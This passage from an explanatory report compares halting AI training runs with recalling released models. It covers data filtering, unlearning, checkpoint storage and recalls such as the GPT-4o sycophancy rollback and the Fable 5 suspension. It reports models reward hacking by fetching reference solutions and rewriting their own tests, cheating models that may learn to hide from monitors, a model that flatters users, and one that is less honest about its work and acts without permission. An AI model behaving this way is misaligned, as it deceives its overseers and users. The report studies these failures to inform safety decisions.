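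If engineers can find the loophole, closing it is a more lasting repair. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents in RL training were obtaining the reference solutions instead of solving the problems. The team cut off the agents' access to the old versions of the code and to most of the internet. This kind of repair can take much longer at a frontier company, as Anthropic's month of checking its environments suggests.

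Developers can also change the reward. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), researchers went back to the pre-RL model and repeated the training with the same programming tasks and settings, but used a monitor that read the model's internal activity to adjust the reward. Cheating stayed low in all three repeats, and the models solved more new problems honestly than models trained without a monitor.

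That result is encouraging and close to the imagined case, but it covers only one set of tasks and three repeats. When the researchers tried another way of adjusting the reward, the reward collapsed and they had to stop early. A model trained against a monitor may also learn to hide its cheating, which would leave the developer worse off than before the rollback.

### A dangerous ability that emerges late in pretraining

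Suppose a $1 billion pretraining run is 80% complete when a test shows that the model could help someone make chemical weapons. Engineers test older checkpoints. The one from 60% of the way through does much worse on questions about chemical weapons, but it is also worse at ordinary chemistry, programming and everything else customers would pay for.

There may be no checkpoint that has the useful abilities but lacks the dangerous one, because pretraining improves them together. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that a system that can reason like a doctoral chemist will also understand explosives.

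The developer has four main choices. The costs below assume that each part of the run costs the same and that results from small models hold at this scale.

| Choice | Further cost | Likely effect on the dangerous ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finish the run and add safeguards | $200 million, plus the safeguards | It stays in the weights |
| Return to the 60% checkpoint and filter the remaining data | $400 million | Somewhat weaker |
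| Finish the run, suppress the ability and train a damaged copy to imitate the result | $800 million to $1 billion | Mostly gone |
| Start again with filtered data | About $1 billion | The model never learns most of it |

Filtering removes the training material that teaches the ability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens in the training data and trained models that learned nothing from those tokens. With the strictest filter, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering also made it slightly worse at biology but left its performance in other subjects about the same.

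The researchers also tried starting the filter later, in models with up to 521 million weights. Waiting until 40% of training was over made filtering about ten times less effective. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, a filter started at 60% would be about 30 times less effective than one used throughout. A developer that wants the full benefit would therefore have to go back almost to the start and lose most of the run.

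The loss would be smaller if the ability came from material the model was trained on near the end. Many developers save specialised data for the last part of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens. If the dangerous material were all in that last part, the developer could go back to just before it and repeat about 9% of the run. But engineers would need to know that the earlier data hadn't also taught the model the ability.

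O'Brien and colleagues also provide the best evidence for starting again. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. The filter that used the least compute looked for suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Even when a second classifier checked some of the flagged documents, filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

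The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge to the finished models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. They did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool might be able to look up the missing information.

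Filtering training data is probably better suited to removing knowledge of pathogens than to removing hacking skill. A model can become a good programmer without reading many documents about dangerous viruses, but finding a flaw in software takes much of the same knowledge as fixing one.

Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a model that already has it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a model with 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean. The researchers trained it to stop predicting Korean while keeping its English. The model seemed to have forgotten Korean, but with a little further training it relearned the language much faster than a model that had never been trained on it.

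Lee and colleagues then used distillation, training a new model from random weights to imitate the one that had unlearned Korean. The new model learned English this way and was much slower to learn Korean afterwards. To save compute, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and training the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. At its strongest setting, this removed the ability about as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

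In the example, that would be $600 million to $800 million on top of the $200 million needed to finish the run. The developer would save little compared with starting again, unless it already planned to distill the model to make it cheaper to operate. The method's main advantage is that engineers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires examining all of it.

Developers could also leave the ability in place and teach the model not to use it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added safety material, such as examples of refusals, to the training data of models with 1.7 billion weights, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. The models that got the material after 20% or 60% were often the safest when they generated text in the ordinary way, but starting at the beginning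 worked best when combined with a method that steers the model away from text likely to be harmful.

So a mid-run checkpoint may not be too late for this kind of training. But the result doesn't apply directly to a rollback, because these models were trained only on safe text until the safety material was added, whereas the developer's 60% checkpoint would already have been trained on the harmful text. Teaching a model to refuse to help with chemical weapons also leaves the knowledge in its weights, so anyone who obtains them can try to train the refusals away.

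Finishing the run with better safeguards is therefore by far the cheapest choice, and essentially what OpenAI did with Astra. It is reasonable if the safeguards work and nobody steals the weights. But even then, the halt has provided time to prepare without removing the danger.

### Finding out when a problem began

In the RL example, knowing that the day-20 checkpoint was sound would save the developer $160 million. If a behavior stays detectable once it appears, engineers can quickly find when it began by testing the middle checkpoint, keeping the half of the run that contains the change, and repeating. Five rounds are enough for 30 daily checkpoints.

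Cheating can fade during training and then return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could rewrite their own programming tests. They did this often during roughly the first ten steps of RL, but their solutions usually failed the rewritten tests. Because the rewriting earned little reward, it became less common, and the models made more honest attempts. When those also earned little, the models went back to rewriting tests, this time successfully. The paper suggests that practicing honest solutions had helped them learn what kind of output would pass.

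A checkpoint saved while the model was behaving honestly would look fine in tests, but if the developer resumed training from it, the cheating could return within days. Engineers should therefore test many checkpoints in order instead of repeatedly halving the range they search.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), the researchers stepped through the saved checkpoints and tested one whenever the average reward had risen by at least 0.05 since the last one they tested. They saved checkpoints every two to ten steps, most often for tasks that the model learned suddenly. They warn that they may have missed stages between saves. A developer that deletes most of its old checkpoints to save space will have much larger gaps between checkpoints.

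A checkpoint can also seem safe when it is very close to gaining the unwanted skill, as Baherwani and colleagues found in their small models. Lee and colleagues' method of exposing hidden abilities could help. Engineers would briefly train a copy of each old checkpoint on the unwanted behaviour and measure how quickly it learned. If the day-20 copy learned to cheat much faster than the day-5 copy, the problem had probably started before day 20. For a dangerous ability, this would mean deliberately creating a dangerous model, so the copies would need strict isolation and prompt deletion.

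### Runs that companies dropped for other reasons

Companies sometimes write off very large runs. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training. A Meta executive quoted in Willison's *Llama 4* called it "our most powerful model yet". A month later, Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) described delays and executives' frustration with the team. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta dropped Behemoth before release because it performed poorly.

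Meta hasn't said what Behemoth cost, but we can estimate it roughly from the model's size and training data. According to Lockwood, Meta trained it on 32,000 GPUs and more than 30 trillion tokens, and the model uses 288 billion of its 2 trillion weights for each token. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the prices and utilization that Denain and Wu assume, that would cost between $62 million and $291 million. Meta planned about $72 billion of capital spending that year, so even the higher figure was 0.4% of it.

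SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence*, as summarised by Analytics India Magazine, offers an explanation of what went wrong with Behemoth. The model is divided into sections called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. Midway through the run, Meta changed how tokens were assigned to experts, which disrupted the experts' specialisation. Meta also switched to data from its own web crawler and struggled to clean it. If this account is right, a developer that returns to a checkpoint and changes the data could run into similar problems, because it is also changing the training recipe partway through.

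OpenAI had similar trouble with Orion, its early attempt at GPT-5. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs and that the results fell short each time. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing. Fortune's *What caused OpenAI's 19.6 billion pivot* (2025) also describes disappointing gains over GPT-4. OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5, so it didn't lose everything it had spent.

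These cases show that a large company can survive losing a run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they are poor evidence that it would give up a successful one. Meta seems to have judged that Behemoth wasn't worth finishing, while a model with a startling new ability may well be worth far more than it would cost to finish.

OpenAI's plan to replace its September run with a fresh one is more relevant because the company abandoned that model after it misbehaved. But OpenAI hasn't said how much training it discarded or how good the model was.

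### What is left after giving up a run

A developer that abandons a run keeps its data, code, tests and records of which settings worked. These are very valuable, because final runs use only a small share of R&D compute, and much of what the developer learns from its other R&D will still be useful.

A developer that abandons a run can also use the unfinished model to train smaller ones through distillation. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, Meta used Behemoth to train Scout and Maverick, two smaller Llama 4 models. It released both while Behemoth was still training.

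If the large model is dangerous, student models trained on its outputs may become dangerous too. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the unwanted ability did not transfer to the students because the researchers had first suppressed it in the teacher. Habits can also pass to other models through a model's outputs without anyone noticing, as happened with the goblins.

Hacking skill may not transfer as easily as general ability to a student model trained on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. A US government adviser had accused its maker, Moonshot AI, of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, and the article suggests that this might explain the gap. This is weak evidence, because it rests on an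 accusation and the gap could have other causes. A developer should test each student model for the dangerous ability instead of assuming that a smaller model is safe.

### Keeping or deleting the checkpoints

The checkpoints from an abandoned run still exist and could be stolen. To use a model with one trillion weights, a thief needs only the 16-bit copy, which takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. Suppressing the dangerous ability before storing the model would give little protection, since a few steps of further training can restore the ability. If the thief then published the weights, nobody could recall every copy.

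The company itself may also want to resume the run. If it kept a checkpoint from 80% of the way through a $1 billion run, new managers or a new owner could spend $200 million to finish a model worth $3 billion, a gain of $2.8 billion. If the company had deleted the checkpoint, they would have to spend the full $1 billion and would gain $2 billion. Deletion therefore reduces the incentive to build the model but doesn't remove it. Retraining also gets cheaper over time. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, training the same model from scratch will cost about $250 million after two years.

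Deleting the model is more useful for preventing theft than for keeping the developer from returning to it, because an outsider who lacks the data, the code and a large cluster can't easily repeat the run. Deletion has to cover backups, copies that staff made for testing and any student models that inherited the ability. Deleting only the optimizer state would achieve little, since a run can continue without it after a short warm-up.

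A developer has good reasons not to delete the checkpoints immediately. If the alarm was false, deletion would destroy $800 million of work because of a faulty test. Investigators need the checkpoints to find out when the problem began and whether the company's account of it is true. Old checkpoints can also help with prevention. The monitor in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* came from an earlier checkpoint of the model it monitored. If people have already been harmed, the company may have a legal duty to preserve the evidence.

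Storage is a minor concern, since a full 14-terabyte checkpoint would cost a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Whether to keep or delete the checkpoints depends on how dangerous the weights are and how well the company can guard them. If the model merely cheats on its tests, keeping them is probably right. If it could help someone kill thousands of people, a sensible compromise would be to keep a single encrypted copy offline and set a date for deleting it once the investigation is over. Unlocking the copy would require several people, at least one of them from outside the company.

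## Halting in training compared with recalling a released model

The fifth premise also claims that a halt removes a danger more surely than a recall would. How true that is depends mostly on how the company released the model. The company can switch off a model within hours if it runs only on the company's own machines, but it can't take back weights it has published. Many models fall between these cases, because cloud companies and other partners offer them to their own customers.

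| | Halt during training | Recall from the company's own machines | Recall from partners' services | Recall of open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many copies exist | A few, in the company's storage | Many, all under the company's control | Many, some in other companies' services | Nobody knows |
| Who must agree | The company's managers | The managers, under pressure from customers | The managers and every partner | Everyone who has a copy |
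| Who depends on the model | Hardly anyone, unless staff already use it | Customers | Customers and the partners' customers | Anyone who has built something on it |
| Evidence of danger | Tests of an unfinished model | Tests of the finished model and records of its use | The same, though partners may hold some of the records | Tests and reports from outsiders |
| What the company can undo | Recent learning, but not past actions | Future use, but not past answers | The same, once every partner has acted | Almost nothing |

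The better a recall works, the less additional damage a halt prevents. Suppose a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage for every month it stayed in use. If the company could recall it after one month, halting the run would prevent about $1 billion of damage, so the $200 million pause from the earlier example would be worthwhile only if the chance of the model being dangerous were above 20%. If nobody could recall the model and the damage went on for ten months, the pause would be worthwhile at any chance above 2%.

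Some harm happens too fast for a recall to help. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to responding when a released model proves dangerous, gives the example of a user who has already circulated a model's design for a pathogen. Withdrawing the model may prevent further designs, but the first one remains in circulation.

### Models on the company's own machines

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning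 users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The episode lasted about four days, and switching versions took only the last of them. OpenAI had a good replacement in a model people had been using the week before, so users lost very little by going back to it.

The release also gave OpenAI evidence it hadn't gotten from testing. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and decided to launch.

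Rare failures are especially easy to miss before release. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, the same failure would happen about 500 times a week. The company would probably hear about it soon, but only after it had affected users.

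Keeping a popular model off the market can be harder than removing it. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back within days (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). Sam Altman admitted that the company "for sure underestimated" how much users cared about some of the older model's qualities (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

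OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to replace it with a newer model, so it lost little by giving in to its users. It might have refused if it had thought the old model was dangerous. Still, customers can make a recall hard to sustain, and a halt in training avoids this pressure because customers aren't yet using the model.

Earlier recalls were easier because few people had come to rely on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as customers built more products on them.

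### Models that partners also offer

By 2026, a model could reach many other companies' products within three days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called government officials about the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

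On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching both off for everyone. About four hours after the order, Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Foundry service and the coding tool GitHub Copilot also lost access to Fable, and that sessions already under way began to fail.

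So partners can carry out a recall quickly, at least when a government order leaves them little choice. Amazon had also helped to raise the alarm, so it had no reason to resist. A partner that doubted the danger might take longer, especially if it held its own copy of the weights and had promised its customers uninterrupted service. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers' contracts give them the right to withdraw a model, and that customers in critical services keep a fallback.

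After three days on the market, Fable was unavailable for nearly three weeks. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model on its own services the next day. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to be arranged separately. Customers could use Anthropic's other models throughout the recall, which limited the disruption.

### Withdrawing part of a model

A company can often restrict a released model without removing it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams sort the possible responses into five groups, most of which have a rough equivalent in an RL run.

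| Response after release | Example | Nearest equivalent in an RL run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict users | Block people who misuse the model, or serve only approved customers | Let fewer staff use copies of the model |
| Limit how often people use it | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Generate fewer attempts at a time |
| Restrict its abilities | Filter out dangerous answers | Take away tools |
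| Restrict its uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | Pause only the riskiest tasks, as Anthropic did |
| Shut it down | Withdraw the model from the market | Halt the run |

Pretraining offers fewer options. The model has no users or tools, so the developer can do little except change the data or stop.

An advantage of acting after release is that a small restriction, if it works, can be cheap enough to justify on weak evidence. A cap on prompts that cost a company $5 million and prevented half of $10 billion in damage would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were above 0.1%, one-twentieth of the 2% needed to justify the example pause.

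Restrictions also need preparation. The order about Fable restricted only certain users, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut the model down for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) discusses the same range of responses and adds that a company must set thresholds for using them and keep continuous records of what the model does. Anthropic required customer data for Fable to be stored for 30 days, partly so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It said this requirement had real drawbacks with customers.

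Anthropic had more options when it brought the models back. It first restored Mythos 5 to a set of approved American organisations. Before returning Fable to customers, it strengthened the safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found, and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

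A company can also limit access from the start. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) mentions a request that OpenAI offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. A small group of users is less likely to reveal a rare failure, but the company can withdraw the model without upsetting millions of people.

### Open weights

None of this works once a company has published the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering it but couldn't make anyone delete it. Even if people deleted 99.9% of one month's downloads, more than 3,000 would remain, and anyone with a copy can make more.

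Websites that host models can remove them, but this has little effect on copies elsewhere. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November. Another site, Pirate Face, offers open models as torrents, which users download from one another's computers, and advertises that nobody can take them down.

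Developers can't rely on updates to fix an open model after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update helps only if users choose to install it. Someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards is unlikely to do that.

Cloud companies could still interfere with large-scale misuse. The largest open models need a lot of hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest that cloud companies, which supply the computers for most large deployments, could help find and shut down harmful ones. This would be much less effective against attackers with their own machines.

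The case for halting in training is therefore strongest when a developer plans to publish the weights. The developer can stop the run or decide against publication at the end, but it must act before the first download. Tse and colleagues argue that tests should trigger precautions at a lower level of danger for open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues recommend releasing such models in stages. A developer could first offer the model through its own service for a few months, while it can still recall it, then publish the weights only if it found no serious problems in how people used the model.

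The effect of a halt also depends on what other people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging open releases by their marginal risk, which is the danger they add beyond that of existing models and other technologies. In February it estimated that the leading open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If an open model from another developer will have the same dangerous ability in nine months, halting one closed run delays public access to that ability by nine months at most.

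### Where a halt compares badly

Outsiders can demand a recall because they can use the model and find its flaws. The Fable recall began when researchers at another company found a weakness in the model. They couldn't have found it while the model was still in training, and no one outside would have known to ask for a halt.

But outside pressure doesn't guarantee good decisions. Anthropic tested the examples in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models, including its own older ones, could identify the same software flaws and write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic wanted its model back, so its account isn't neutral. If these findings are right, the government withdrew a model available to hundreds of millions of people because of a capability that other models also had. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known about the release in advance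 and hadn't objected.

A company can also avoid both a halt and a recall by finishing the run and not releasing the model. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The model was due out in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that it was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models but behaved worse than its predecessor, being less honest with users about what it had done and pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission.

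The best argument against halting in pretraining may be that the developer can finish the model and then not release it. The finished model is easier to test than a checkpoint, and no customers will complain if it is never released. Since the model can't act during pretraining, finishing that stage adds little immediate danger. Halting has a clearer advantage in the RL stage, because the model could do damage in the remaining weeks. Finishing the run also costs more money and produces a complete model that thieves would want and managers might be tempted to release.

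OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra during its September pause, when concern about safety inside the company was unusually high. By December it had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. This shows that a company can decline to release a nearly finished model, at least when it expects a better one soon.

Comparing a halt with a recall can also make the period before release look safer than it is. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests in July 2026. Someone could also steal a halted model from storage.

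Other dangers appear only after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that new tools or better prompting can make a released model more capable than it was in its original tests. The model's weights don't change, so even the most careful monitoring of the training run might have missed the danger. A company therefore needs to be able to recall its models even if it is very good at halting runs.

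### A model that already does the company's research

Halting and recalling are less distinct when staff use a model before its training is over. Engineers can take a checkpoint from an RL run and use copies of it to write code and run experiments while the original continues to train. If managers halt the run, the original stops learning, but the copies keep running until someone withdraws them too.

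That withdrawal is simpler than an ordinary recall in some ways. Every copy is on machines the company controls, and no outside customer has to agree. The difficulty is that the company's own researchers now depend on the model. If it makes research k times as fast, losing it for a number of days sets the work back by

days lost = days without the model × (1 − 1/k)

A company that withdrew a model for 14 days would lose 4.7 days of progress if the model made research 1.5 times as fast, and 9.3 days if it made research three times as fast. A sudden gain in ability can therefore make the model more dangerous and managers more reluctant to give it up.

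The model's work is also hard to undo. A rollback wouldn't remove any code the model had written for the training program or for monitoring the run. Engineers would have to check that code, probably without their best coding assistant. They could make this easier by recording which model wrote each change, and by not letting a model edit the systems meant to monitor or stop it.

OpenAI's September pause is some evidence that a company can stop training its best models and stop using them with tools at the same time. The order about Fable also affected internal work, since it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. But Fable was a finished model, and neither case shows how a company would cope if it had to withdraw a model that was doing most of its research.

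### A model that keeps learning from its users

Suppose a company updates a model every day using the model's conversations with customers. Training never ends and the model is always on the market, so the company never has a chance to halt training before release.

GPT-4o was a partial example of a model that keeps learning after release. OpenAI made five major updates to it in ChatGPT in about a year, and the one it reversed had been trained with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, OpenAI trained and tested each update before releasing it. A model that learned continually might change too often for each version to be tested first. If a thorough test took a week and the model changed daily, it would have changed seven times before the results came back.

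The company could easily stop the learning by freezing the weights, and hardly any machines would stand idle because customers could keep using the latest version. But if that version were dangerous, it would still be in public use after the freeze, so the company would have to recall it and roll back to an earlier one. To know which earlier version was safe, the company would need to have kept and tested enough of them. If large customers each had their own version that learned from their staff, the company might have to find a safe earlier version for each customer.

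User ratings could also hide the problem or make it worse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had helped weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People in the trial had liked the result. If a model learned every day to please its users in a harmful way, they might rate it higher as it got worse and complain when the company reversed the change.

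O'Brien, Ee and Williams warned in 2023 that small updates could be risky if released without the tests a new model gets. A company could hold each update back for a week to test it. Customers would get improvements a week later, but the company could again stop a dangerous update before anyone used it.
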